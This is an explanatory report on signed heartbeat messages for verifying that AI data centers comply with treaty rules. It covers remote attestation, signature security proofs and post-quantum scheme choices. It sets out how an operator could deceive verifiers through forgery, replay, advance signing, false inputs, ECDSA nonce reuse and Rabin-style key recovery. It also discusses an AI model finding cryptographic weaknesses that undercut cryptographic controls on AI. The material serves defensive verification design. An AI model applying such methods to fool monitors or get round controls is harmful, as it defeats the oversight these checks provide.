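# Signed status messages for verifying that AI data centers follow the rules

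## What signed status messages are meant to show

A signed status message is a short statement that a data center sends on a fixed schedule, with a digital signature that lets a distant party check which device produced it. Researchers see hardware-signed messages as one possible way to verify that data centers follow rules about AI. A regulator, or another state under a treaty, would receive the messages and treat an invalid or missing one as a warning. The parts come from ordinary computer security, where companies already use signed reports to check that their servers run approved software. No treaty yet uses a complete scheme of this kind.

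Suppose that a company runs a site with 100,000 AI chips and has agreed not to train any AI model there without declaring it first. Every ten minutes, a device at the site sends a signed message that the site is following this rule, or 144 messages a day. The site's size is realistic, since Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, require their monitoring design to work with around 100,000 AI chips and more. Engineers call such a stream a heartbeat, because an interruption is also a signal. Companies use the same method on office computers. *Endpoint Health Beacon*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND's catalogue of defensive techniques, describes machines that send their status on a schedule, so that missing messages may point to a break-in.

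### Why inspections and logs are not enough

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that without verification, states may be unable to make deals they would otherwise want. A state can use satellites and spies to learn things such as where a rival is building data centers and how much power they draw. But it needs the rival's cooperation to learn reliably and in detail what the chips are computing.

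Inspectors are the traditional form of cooperation, but they are not always on site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count computing as "large-scale" when it amounts to what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Work on that scale, such as 5,000 chips running for three months, would take the example site four and a half days if spread evenly over all its chips, and inspectors who came once a quarter could easily miss it. Some physical checks can run continuously. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that the two sides jointly monitor the gates of a data center, with the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent, and think this feasible in under two years. However, gate monitoring shows only whether chips leave the building, not what programs run on them.

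The operator's own logs cover every minute, but the operator can rewrite them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that a log is only as reliable as the system that produced it. If a signed message reached the verifier at 14:20, no later edit at the site can change it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists audit trails that are hard to falsify among the available tools, but holds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, describes a more ambitious goal, in which AI companies could prove to regulators that they are meeting security requirements "moment to moment", but notes that the technology for this exists only as a patchwork.

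### One message, from measurement to decision

If a status message is due at 14:20, then just before that time the verifier sends the site a nonce, a random value that it uses only once. The device at the site has to include this value in its signed reply. Since nobody could have guessed the value in advance, the reply must be newer than the nonce.

The next step is measurement, in which software on the servers computes hashes of the firmware, the operating system and the running programs. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file that anyone can compute with a public procedure. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file that matches it. In this field, a "measurement" is a hash recorded to reveal later changes to the software.

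In the example, the signing device collects reports from the site's other devices and sends the verifier a combined report, so the site does not need 100,000 separate exchanges with the verifier. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes this arrangement in a large network router, where one main unit collects reports from all the other units and passes a combined report to the outside. RFC 9334 is the usual reference for remote attestation, in which hardware signs a description of its own identity and software for a distant party to check. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it for information and does not class it as an Internet standard.

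The device now puts the message together. The closest published design is a draft for cloud computing, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026). Each message in that draft contains the machine's identity, its status, a counter that goes up with every message, and the time. The signature covers all of these, so changing any of them afterwards would invalidate the signature. The example message also contains the nonce.

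The device signs messages using a pair of keys. The secret key is a large number that should never leave the device. The public key is mathematically related to the secret key, and anyone may have a copy, because it is infeasible to work out the secret key from the public one.

A digital signature is a string of bits that the device computes from the message's hash and the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches this exact message. The verifier can also show the signed message to a third party as evidence of where it came from, which matters when treaty members have to convince each other. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which sets the US government's rules for digital signatures, stresses that all of this depends on keeping the secret key secret.

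The message then travels over the operator's own network. The operator can read, delay or discard it, but if they change even one bit, the signature no longer matches the message.

The verifier first has to confirm that the public key it is using belongs to a genuine device. The evidence for this is a certificate, which is a statement to that effect signed by the manufacturer. The verifier checks the certificate with the manufacturer's public key, which it keeps on file. It then checks the message's signature, nonce and counter, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

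These checks have to end at a root of trust, the hardware and built-in key on which all the device's other checks depend. One definition in NIST's glossary entry for *roots of trust* is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". If the root of trust is bad, the later checks can all succeed without proving anything.

The software that measures and signs may run in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA all have versions. Many users check such an environment only when it starts, and Spina and colleagues wrote their draft because an attacker can change the software afterwards. Regular messages shorten the unchecked period to the time between two measurements.

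The verifier's last step is to decide how to respond. If everything fits, it records the message and waits for the next one at 14:30. If something is wrong, Baker and colleagues suggest steps of rising severity, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a demand that the operator temporarily pause its machines. Someone must be ready to take these steps. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that reports do nothing for security if they end up in a log nobody reads. The verifier also needs a rule for missing messages. Spina and colleagues recommend a window of twice the reporting interval, so the example site could stay silent for 20 minutes before the verifier withdrew its trust.

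### Who does what

RFC 9334 has its own names for the parties.

| In the example | Role in RFC 9334 | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Signing device, with the servers it reports on | Attester | Produces the signed evidence |
| Regulator's or treaty partner's technical office | Verifier | Checks the evidence against a policy |
| Government or treaty body | Relying party | Acts on the result |
| Manufacturer of the signing device | Endorser | Vouches for the device and its key |
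| Operator, the company that runs the site | None | Owns the chips, the building and the network |

One organization can hold several roles. For example, a regulator that both checks the messages and acts on them is both verifier and relying party. The last row matters more because RFC 9334 has no role for the attester's owner, who is the party under suspicion here. Papers on AI treaties do have a term for this party. Baker and colleagues call it the "prover", the party that tries to prove its compliance, "perhaps falsely".

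### When the operator is the suspect

A company that rents cloud servers mostly trusts the cloud provider. It worries about hackers, other customers on the same machine and perhaps a dishonest employee of the provider. Birkholz and colleagues note that whoever physically possesses a device can attack it in several ways, so a verifier may trust devices on its own premises and distrust those that others own. In the example, every device is on the suspect's premises.

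The draft by Spina and colleagues partly covers this situation. They assume an attacker inside the cloud company who controls the operating system, the storage and the network. MITRE's companion document, *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026), adds the provider's own attestation service to the list of possible attackers, since it could issue valid-looking tokens for the wrong machine or withhold tokens. But the draft excludes physical attacks, such as opening a chip and probing its circuits, and leaves those to the cloud provider's own security. In the example, this would make the party under suspicion responsible for protecting the evidence. The draft therefore describes the format of the messages well but is a poor guide to how far a treaty partner could rely on them.

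A state may also be backing the operator. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes the worst case, in which a government colludes with all its domestic companies, has the best hackers in the world and can secretly rehearse its attacks on copies of the equipment. If one of those companies makes the signing device, its certificates provide little assurance. Experts disagree widely on whether hardware can be good enough for use between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

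The verifier has one advantage, because an operator that wants to stay in the treaty has to cheat without anyone noticing, and a single failure can expose it. Cankaya points out that switching off the monitoring equipment would not be enough, because the verifier would notice that the reports had stopped. The operator has to keep plausible reports coming while it breaks the rule.

### Seven ways to deceive the verifier

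An operator with a forbidden training run to hide could try any of the following, and each meets a different part of the scheme.

- Forge a message. The operator writes the text itself and makes up a signature; the signature scheme answers this, because nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid one.
- Replay a message. The operator sends Monday's honest message again on Tuesday; the counter and the nonce answer this, because both will be out of date.
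- Sign in advance. While the site is still behaving, the operator gets the real device to sign a week of messages with rising counters and future times; the nonce answers this, because nobody knows next week's random values.
- Relay another machine's answer. The operator forwards the nonce to a clean machine elsewhere and presents its reply as the site's own; the answer is to bind the key to one particular machine, in a place that the verifier knows.
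- Steal the key. The operator extracts the secret key from the device and can then sign whatever it likes; the tamper resistance of the hardware has to answer this.
- Feed the device false inputs. The operator leaves the device alone and falsifies the readings that go into it; protected measurements and independent sensors have to answer this.
- Compute elsewhere. The operator trains its model on chips that the device does not cover; the messages have no answer to this, and the verifier has to count chips and look for hidden sites by other means.

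A message is authentic if the right device signed it at the right time and nobody has altered it since. Forgery, replay, advance signing, relay and key theft are all attacks on authenticity. A report is true only if the site kept to the rule. False inputs and hidden computing make the report untrue while leaving every message authentic.

Signing hardware often relies on other components for the information it signs. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of the Trusted Platform Module, a common security chip that does not collect information about the computer and must receive the values from another component. Trusted Computing Group describes signed claims as statements about things "the device believes to be true". A signature lets a recipient check where such a claim came from, but it does not make the claim more accurate.

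At the example site, the device could sign a false message without being attacked. Many AI software packages can be used both to answer customers' questions and to train a new model, and their hash is the same in both uses. If such a package were on the approved list, the device would measure it correctly, find it on the list and sign a message reporting compliance during a forbidden training run. The verifier would receive authentic but false messages at 14:20 and 14:30.

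## What a digital signature guarantees and what it assumes

The false messages at 14:20 and 14:30 would carry valid signatures, because a signature protects only the link between a message and the key that signed it. Cryptographers define that link exactly and can prove that nobody can fake it, as long as a particular mathematical problem is too hard to solve. The problems in use had seemed hard enough for years, but in the second half of 2026 AI models found new ways to attack some of them.

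### A game between a forger and a signer

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms, which Bindel, Hale and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Signature Spectrums*, write as follows:

- KeyGen() → (pk, sk) uses random bits to produce a public key pk and a matching secret key sk.
- Sign(sk, m) → sig takes the secret key and a message m and produces a signature.
- Verify(pk, sig, m) → b gives 1 if the signature fits the message and 0 if it does not.

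The signing device at the example site runs KeyGen once, before it goes into service, and then runs Sign every ten minutes. The verifier runs Verify on every message it receives.

*A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) gives the standard definition of security for such a scheme. They complained that people called schemes "secure" without specifying against what kind of attack, so they separated what an attacker has to work with from what counts as success. Attackers range from one who knows only the public key to one who can repeatedly choose a message, get the real signer to sign it, and use the result to choose the next, which is called an adaptive chosen-message attack. Their goals range from computing the secret key, which is the hardest, to existential forgery, which is the easiest and means producing a valid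 signature on some new message, even a meaningless one.

A scheme meets the standard if even the strongest attacker cannot feasibly reach the easiest goal. The full name is existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, and cryptographers usually set it out as a game:

1. A challenger runs KeyGen, gives the attacker the public key and keeps the secret key.
2. The attacker sends the challenger a message and gets back a signature. It repeats this as often as it has time for, and may choose each message in the light of the earlier signatures.
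3. The attacker submits a message and a signature. It wins if Verify gives 1 and the challenger never signed that message.

The attacker's "advantage" is its chance of winning. The scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues make this precise with a security parameter, a number the user picks that sets the length of the keys. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as this number grows.

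A forged status message helps an operator hide a violation only if it contains the verifier's latest nonce and a believable report. A signature scheme that rules out existential forgery prevents forged signatures even on meaningless messages, so it leaves a margin of safety.

### Messages that the operator chooses

Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose what the signer signs, and they justify this with the example of a notary public, who has to sign more or less any document a client brings in. The signing device is in much the same position, because the operator decides which programs run, when machines restart and how much power they draw, and all of this can end up in a message. The operator could try thousands of harmless configurations and collect a signature on each.

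One early scheme shows how much damage this can do. In 1979, Michael Rabin proposed that the public key be a number n, the product of two large primes that only the signer knows. To sign a message, written as a number, the signer finds a square root of it modulo n, meaning a number whose square leaves the message as the remainder when divided by n. Finding such a root from n alone is at least as hard as factoring n, so the scheme looks strong.

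Suppose a scheme signs a number by returning one of its square roots modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. An attacker who can choose messages can quickly find those primes. The attacker picks a random number x, asks for a signature on x² modulo n, and receives some root y. The signer does not know x, so about half the time y is neither x nor −x modulo n, and then x + y shares a prime factor with n. For example, if n = 77 and x = 10, then x² is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The signer may return 45, since 45² = 2,025 also leaves 23. The sum of 10 and 45 is 55, which shares the factor 11 with 77, so the attacker learns that 77 = 7 × 11. The same calculation is easy even when n has hundreds of digits. If a status device used this scheme, an operator who could control the contents of a few messages could learn the secret key without opening the device.

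The original form of RSA, the best-known signature scheme, has a milder weakness of this kind. The signature on a product of two numbers equals the product of their signatures, so an attacker can collect signatures on two harmless numbers and multiply them to get a signature on their product. Modern versions of RSA prevent this by hashing and padding the message before signing it.

### From the game to the status messages

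The definition carries over to status messages by a short proof. Suppose that the operator has a method which, with probability p, gets the verifier to accept a status message that the device never signed. Anyone could use that method to play the game:

1. The player receives a public key from the challenger and presents it to the operator's method as the key of the signing device.
2. Whenever the method causes the device to report something, the player writes out the corresponding status message and has the challenger sign it. To the method, this looks exactly like the real device.
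3. When the method produces the message that the verifier would accept, the player submits it with its signature.

The verifier accepts a message only if Verify returns 1. The device never signed this message, so the challenger in the game never signed it either. The player therefore wins with probability p. If nobody can win the game with more than negligible probability, p is negligible.

The proof holds only if the verifier has the right public key and two different reports never produce the same string of bits. If a device writes its fields one after another without separators, status code 1 with counter 23 gives "123", and so does status code 12 with counter 3. A signature on one report is then valid for the other. Fixed-length fields prevent this. The key should also sign only status messages, because otherwise the operator might get the device to sign a log entry that the verifier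 could read as a report.

Practical schemes usually sign a hash of the message, so they also assume that the hash function is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Lecture slides from the University of Oxford state the theorem that if a scheme is unforgeable for short messages of fixed length and the hash function is collision-resistant, then signing the hash is unforgeable for messages of any length. If the operator could find a true report and a false one with the same hash, it could let the device sign the true report and then attach the signature to the false one.

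The guarantee gets slightly weaker as the number of devices grows. Suppose each of the site's 100,000 chips signs with its own key, and the operator succeeds if it can forge a message from any one of them. If the chance of forging a message from a single device is at most ε, the operator's chance of success with N devices is at most N × ε.

To see why, suppose the player assigns the challenger's public key to one device picked at random, then makes the keys for the other N − 1 devices and signs on their behalf. The operator's method has no way to distinguish the challenger's key from the others, so its forgery is for the chosen device with probability 1/N. If the method succeeds with probability p, the player therefore wins the game with probability p/N. This is at most ε, so p is at most N × ε. The argument still works if the operator has extracted some devices' keys, provided the forgery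 is for a device whose key is still secret.

With 100,000 devices (about 2¹⁶·⁶) and an advantage of 2⁻¹²⁸ against each, the bound is about 2⁻¹¹¹, or roughly one chance in 3 × 10³³.

The figure of 2⁻¹²⁸ applies to a single guess, but the operator can use its AI chips to make many. If each of the 100,000 chips performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the site performs about 2⁹¹ operations in a year. If every operation tested one guess, and each guess had a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of success, the bound for all the devices together would be about one in a million. The actual risk is lower because testing a guess takes thousands of operations. The operator's computing power is therefore not a serious threat without a better algorithm.

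### What the proof leaves out

Replaying an old signed message does not count as forgery, so the security proof does not rule it out. Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly make this exception, comparing a replay to "passing around an authentic handwritten signature". The verifier must detect replays by checking counters and nonces in the signed contents, not by looking for repeated signatures. In ECDSA, a widely used scheme, a signature is a pair of numbers (r, s), and anyone can turn it into a second valid signature on the same message by replacing s with its negative. A verifier that looked for repeated signatures would mistake the altered copy for a new message.

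The proof also does not cover stolen keys or signed messages whose contents are false. In the game, only the challenger has the secret key, and the challenger signs any text the attacker submits, whether true or not.

### Why a shared key would not do

A message authentication code, or MAC, does a similar job with a single secret key that both sides hold. The device uses the key to compute a short tag for each message. The verifier recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key and checks that the two tags match. Lecture notes by the computer scientist David Wagner describe MAC security with almost the same game, in which a forger obtains tags on messages of her choice and still cannot make a valid tag for a new message.

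MACs are fast, and a tag takes up only 16 or 32 bytes. They use symmetric cryptography, where both parties share one key, and these methods are less vulnerable to quantum computers. Regenscheid (2026) notes in slides on NIST's plans that approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security will stay approved. A MAC could be enough for a regulator that only needs to convince itself.

A shared-key tag would cause trouble in a treaty, because anyone who can check a tag can also make one. Suppose state A monitors a site in state B and shows the other members a message in which the device reports an undeclared training run. State B can reply that A wrote the message itself, and the other members cannot tell who is right. With signatures, A has only the public key and could not have made the message. B would have to argue that someone stole the device's key, which experts could investigate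 by examining the hardware.

More verifiers make the problem worse. If five treaty members share one MAC key, each can deceive the other four with forged reports. A thief who stole the key from any member's office could also forge reports, whereas stealing a public key would gain the thief nothing. MACs may still be useful inside the site, for messages from the servers to the signing device. The verifier could not check those MAC tags itself, so it would have to trust the signing device to pass the reports on correctly.

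### Choosing a scheme

Every signature scheme depends on some mathematical problem being hard to solve. The main candidate schemes differ in which problem they rely on and in the size of their keys and signatures.

| Scheme | Problem it depends on | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, curve P-256 | Elliptic-curve logarithms | 64 | 64 |
| Ed25519 | Elliptic-curve logarithms | 32 | 64 |
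| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA, small 128-bit version | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 |
| LMS, tree of height 20 | Hash functions | 56 | 1,772 |
| XMSS, tree of height 20 | Hash functions | 68 | 2,820 |

Sizes for LMS and XMSS vary with their settings, and the table uses common settings with a 256-bit hash. The size differences between schemes matter little for status messages. At 144 messages a day, SLH-DSA signatures from one device add up to 1.1 megabytes. If all 100,000 chips sent their own messages with ML-DSA-44, the signatures would add up to 35 gigabytes a day, which an ordinary home internet connection could carry. Size can still matter for a small security chip with little memory, but otherwise the verifier can choose a scheme by how confident it is that the underlying problem is hard to solve.

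ECDSA and Ed25519 use points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together. The secret key is a large number d, and the public key is a fixed point added to itself d times. Computing the public key is quick, but no published method can feasibly recover d from it on an ordinary computer, though a large quantum computer could do so.

Another weakness of ECDSA, which matters when the device sits in the suspect's building, is that it needs a new secret random number k for every signature. If h is the message's hash and d is the private key, the signature contains s = (h + r·d)/k, where r depends only on k and all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. Two signatures with the same k have the same r, so an observer can compute k = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂) and then d = (s₁·k − h₁)/r. An operator that controls the device's power and temperature might be able to make its random numbers repeat. Ed25519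 removes this risk by deriving k from the message and a stored secret.

**Structured lattices.** ML-DSA is NIST's main standard for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Its security relies on s being very hard to find from t = A·s + e, a system of linear equations with small errors e added to the results. School algebra would be enough to find s if there were no errors. To keep keys short, ML-DSA builds A from blocks with a regular algebraic structure, and the 2026 results exploit this kind of structure.

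The signature schemes SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS depend only on the security of a hash function. The other schemes also hash their messages, so choosing one of these three adds almost no new assumptions.

Hash-based signatures are built from keys that can sign only once. In the simplest version, which Leslie Lamport invented, the signer draws two secret random values for each of the 256 bits in a message's hash and publishes the hashes of all 512 values. To sign, it reveals one value per bit, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. The verifier hashes the revealed values and compares the results with the published hashes.

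LMS and XMSS use a more compact variant and combine many one-time keys in a tree. The signer hashes the keys in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value is left, which serves as the public key. A tree of height 20 holds 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, one-time keys. They would last about 20 years at one signature every ten minutes, or two years at one a minute. If the operator could trigger a signature every second, it would use up the tree in 12 days, so the device should refuse requests outside the agreed schedule.

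LMS and XMSS are "stateful", meaning the device has to remember which keys it has already used, because reusing a key can let an attacker forge reports. In Lamport's version, the hashes of two messages differ in about half their bits, and signing both messages with the same key reveals both secret values for each of those bits. After four messages with the same key, a forger lacks one of the values for only about 32 bits. The forger can then vary the wording of a false report until its hash has the right values in those 32 places, which takes around four billion tries, or seconds on a graphics card. In the compact variant that LMS and XMSS use, a single reuse can be enough.

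Such reuse can happen by accident if someone restores a backup, or if the power fails after the device has signed but before it has recorded the key as used. At the example site, the operator controls the power and could cause this failure on purpose. The device should therefore record a key as used before it releases the signature, so that a power cut can only waste a key. It also needs memory that the operator cannot set back to an earlier state. SLH-DSA avoids the problem because it picks keys from such a large collection that the device doesn't need to record which ones it has used. That seems worth the extra few kilobytes per message when a suspect holds the device.

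### How the assumptions stood in December 2026

NIST's final transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), covers the move away from methods that a quantum computer could break, including elliptic-curve signatures. NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve schemes at all approved key sizes after 2030, so anyone who still uses them accepts a risk (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). It will disallow them after 2035, and US federal agencies have an earlier milestone of 2031 for signatures (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

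A more urgent reason appeared on December 2, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't fix them. The companies say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and they plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

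Neither the companies nor the government have named the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether ECDSA and Ed25519 are among them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticizes this secrecy. The advice to switch is still reason enough to keep ECDSA and Ed25519 out of a new verification scheme, at least as its only protection. The secrecy also creates a problem specific to treaties, because the companies gave the details to the US government. A rival state that relied on one of the unnamed algorithms could not rule out that the United States was able to forge its messages.

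In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack by its model Claude Mythos Preview that significantly weakens HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. Two researchers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already shown that if HAWK's lattice had a certain kind of symmetry, an attacker could recover the secret key by solving a problem of roughly half the original dimension (The Hacker News, 2026). The model found that symmetry. HAWK had reached the third round of NIST's search for additional signature schemes, and its designers withdrew it (Wetmore, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, 2026). No deployed system was affected.

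On November 30 Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for problems on the family of structured lattices that ML-DSA uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not break ML-DSA. Using it to break the smallest version, ML-DSA-44, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations than that but are still far from practical.

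The result matters because the attack's running time grows much more slowly with n, the size of each structured block, than cryptographers had expected. They had expected exponential growth, roughly like 2ⁿ, but the new algorithm's running time grows like n raised to a multiple of log n. Ignoring constants, going from n = 256 to n = 1,024 raises 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴, but raises n to the power log₂ n only from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰. The constants are so large that the attack is infeasible at the sizes in use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the standardized lattice schemes use fixed block sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024, much smaller than the attack requires. ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by using more blocks.

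Ryan recommends that current ML-DSA users do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes. NIST (2026) announced on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. CIRG is more cautious and expects improvements to the attack soon, although it leaves open whether these will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It advises new users to choose the highest security level they can support and to make schemes easy to replace. This advice suits a verification device because nobody has yet built one that would need changing.

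Hash-based signatures have held up best. The companies' assurance about NIST's post-quantum standards covers SLH-DSA, which uses the same hash function families as LMS and XMSS.

These events also count against a common argument in AI safety, that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in proposing to control such an AI with signed rules. It estimates that trying every 256-bit key would take around 10⁴⁷ years, even with an enormous number of computers. The paper states that its proof depends on the usual assumptions, but a more intelligent attacker can undermine those assumptions. Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK that made most of the work unnecessary, so it did not try every key.

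### Signatures for devices that have to last

A signing device that goes into service in 2027 with 20 years' worth of one-time keys would run until 2047, twelve years after NIST stops allowing elliptic curves. Its certificates may last just as long. Bindel and colleagues note that root certificates, on which all the others depend, are often valid for 20 years or more. They also cite research showing that attacks published by 2023 had broken 48% of the proposals in the first round of NIST's original post-quantum competition, and 36% of those that NIST selected for the second. The surviving proposals have had much more scrutiny, but few people would want a treaty to depend on any one of them staying secure for two decades.

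One precaution is to make the algorithm replaceable. The draft framework by Spina and colleagues requires a NIST post-quantum scheme such as ML-DSA for signing status events, and an implementer can replace the scheme in software. However, the chip makers' own attestation signatures, which vouch for the hardware, use algorithms fixed in the chip. Anyone who could break an older algorithm there could forge a certificate for their own ML-DSA key and sign status messages with it, without having to break ML-DSA. Spina and colleagues therefore want operators to disclose the algorithm used at every layer, so that the verifier can find the weakest one.

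Replacement is risky because an attacker who can forge a software update can install a program that signs false messages. The device therefore needs a very dependable signature for updates. Stateful hash-based schemes are suitable because the manufacturer signs few updates and can keep careful records at its own premises. PQC Mandate Tracker's *NIST SP 800-208* summarizes NIST's approval of LMS and XMSS for this purpose.

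The other precaution is to sign every message with two schemes that depend on different mathematical problems. The verifier accepts the message only if both signatures are valid. The operator must then forge both signatures to fake a message, so its chance of success is no higher than against the stronger scheme alone. Bindel and colleagues call this property hybrid unforgeability. ML-DSA-87, which is based on lattices, and SLH-DSA, which is based on hash functions, would be a sensible pair. Their signatures total 12,483 bytes per message, or 1.8 megabytes a day.

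The verifier must require both signatures. Otherwise, someone could remove one and present the message to a recipient who accepts the other alone, which Bindel and colleagues call a stripping attack. This could happen if some treaty members still used older checking software. If the signed text stated that the message has two signatures, a careful recipient could notice that one was missing. Two signatures do not help against physical theft if both keys are in the same chip.

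An old signed message no longer proves anything to a third party once someone can forge signatures from its scheme, because a message dated 2027 could then have been made in 2040. The verifier can prevent this by having an independent body re-sign the archive with a newer scheme while the old one is still secure.

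## How a message shows that it is recent

A valid signature doesn't show when the device made it. The Verify algorithm doesn't take the time as an input, so a message that passes today will still pass in ten years. The device can include the time in the message, but that time comes from a clock in the operator's building, where the operator might be able to tamper with it.

A message is fresh if the device signed it recently, but a fresh message can still contain old readings. RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) notes that a device may measure its software at startup and store the result until it has a connection and a nonce. The RFC makes the signer responsible for checking that such values are still current. The verifier at the example site therefore needs to know both when the device signed the 14:20 message and when it took the readings.

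### Four ways to misuse genuine messages

Suppose the operator starts a forbidden training run at 14:00 on Tuesday. Every message in these timelines carries a valid signature from the real device.

| Attack | Timeline | What the verifier wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Mon 14:20: the device signs a true report and the verifier accepts it. Tue 14:20: the operator sends it again. | The site was compliant on Tuesday afternoon. |
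| Delay | Tue 13:59: the device signs a true report. 14:00: the run starts. 14:09: the operator delivers the report. | The site was compliant at 14:09. |
| Reordering | Tue 13:50: the device reports approved software. 14:00: it reports unknown software. 14:01: the operator delivers the 14:00 message first and the 13:50 message second. | The unknown software has gone. |
| Signing in advance | Sun: the operator sets the device's clock forward and collects 1,008 true reports with dates in the coming week. Mon to Sun: it releases one every ten minutes. | The site was compliant all week. |

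The operator could also delay a report of unknown software until after the run has finished, when it is much less useful. Signing messages in advance gives the operator the most freedom, because it could switch the device off for the week once it has the 1,008 messages.

### A nonce from the verifier

If a signed message contains the verifier's nonce, the device must have signed it after the verifier chose the nonce and before the reply arrived. For example, if the verifier sends a nonce at 14:19:50 and receives the reply at 14:20:00, the device signed within those ten seconds. The verifier reads both times from its own clock, so the site's clocks don't affect the result. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) notes that current attestation technology commonly relies on nonces for freshness.

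The nonce does not limit the age of the readings, but an appendix to RFC 9334 gives a way to do so if the device also reports how old its readings were when it signed:

age of reading ≤ (time of reply − time of nonce) + (time of signing − time of reading)

The verifier measures the first difference and the device reports the second. If the first is 10 seconds and the oldest reading was 40 seconds old at signing, that reading was at most 50 seconds old when the message arrived. The device's clock doesn't need to show the correct time, but the verifier has to trust that it runs at the right speed.

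Nonces have to be hard to guess, or the operator could collect signatures on guesses in advance. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) requires at least 64 random bits in nonces that a device uses to request a shared time marker. If the operator got the device to sign one guess a second for a year, the chance that any of the next year's 52,560 nonces matched a guess would be about one in 11 million. At a thousand guesses a second, it would be about one in 11,000. A 256-bit nonce is only 24 bytes longer than a 64-bit one and makes the chance negligible.

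The verifier should also send each nonce as late as it can. If the nonce for 14:20 went out at 14:10, the operator could have the device sign at once, start the forbidden run and deliver the message ten minutes later. If the reply is due within 30 seconds of the nonce, the operator can delay a message by at most 30 seconds. This requires a working connection in both directions every time a message is due.

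### Clocks and counters

A device with a trusted clock can show that a message is recent without receiving anything. It signs the current time, and the verifier accepts the message if that time is close enough to the time on its own clock. Birkholz and colleagues say the permitted difference must cover the largest expected gap between the two clocks. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, or about ten minutes a year.

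Clock drift is a smaller problem than tampering. If the device takes its time from the operator's network, the operator can choose the time and have messages signed in advance. Even if the device has an internal clock, the operator might interfere with it through the power supply or the temperature.

RFC 9334 describes a way to combine nonces and timestamps when clocks are tamper-proof but disagree. The verifier uses one nonce to find the difference between the clocks, then relies on timestamps. If it sends a nonce at 09:00:00 and receives a reply at 09:00:02 that gives the device's time as 08:57:31, the device's clock must be between 2 minutes 29 seconds and 2 minutes 31 seconds slow. With a drift of 1.7 seconds a day, one such exchange a week would keep the uncertainty below about 15 seconds.

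A counter that only rises is simpler, since it needs no clock and no incoming data. The device adds one for each message, and the verifier rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. This prevents replay and reordering, because the 13:50 message has a lower number than the 14:00 message. It does not prevent signing in advance, because the counter shows the order of the messages but not when they were signed. The 1,008 messages signed on Sunday have rising numbers, so the verifier sees the sequence it expects.

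### Shared and public random values

A verifier with thousands of sites may not want to send each one its own nonce. The *Epoch Markers* draft proposes a central service, the "Epoch Bell", that sends the same signed marker to everyone. Each marker starts a new period, or epoch, and a device includes the marker in its message to show that the message belongs to that epoch. One message can then serve several verifiers, which suits a treaty with many members.

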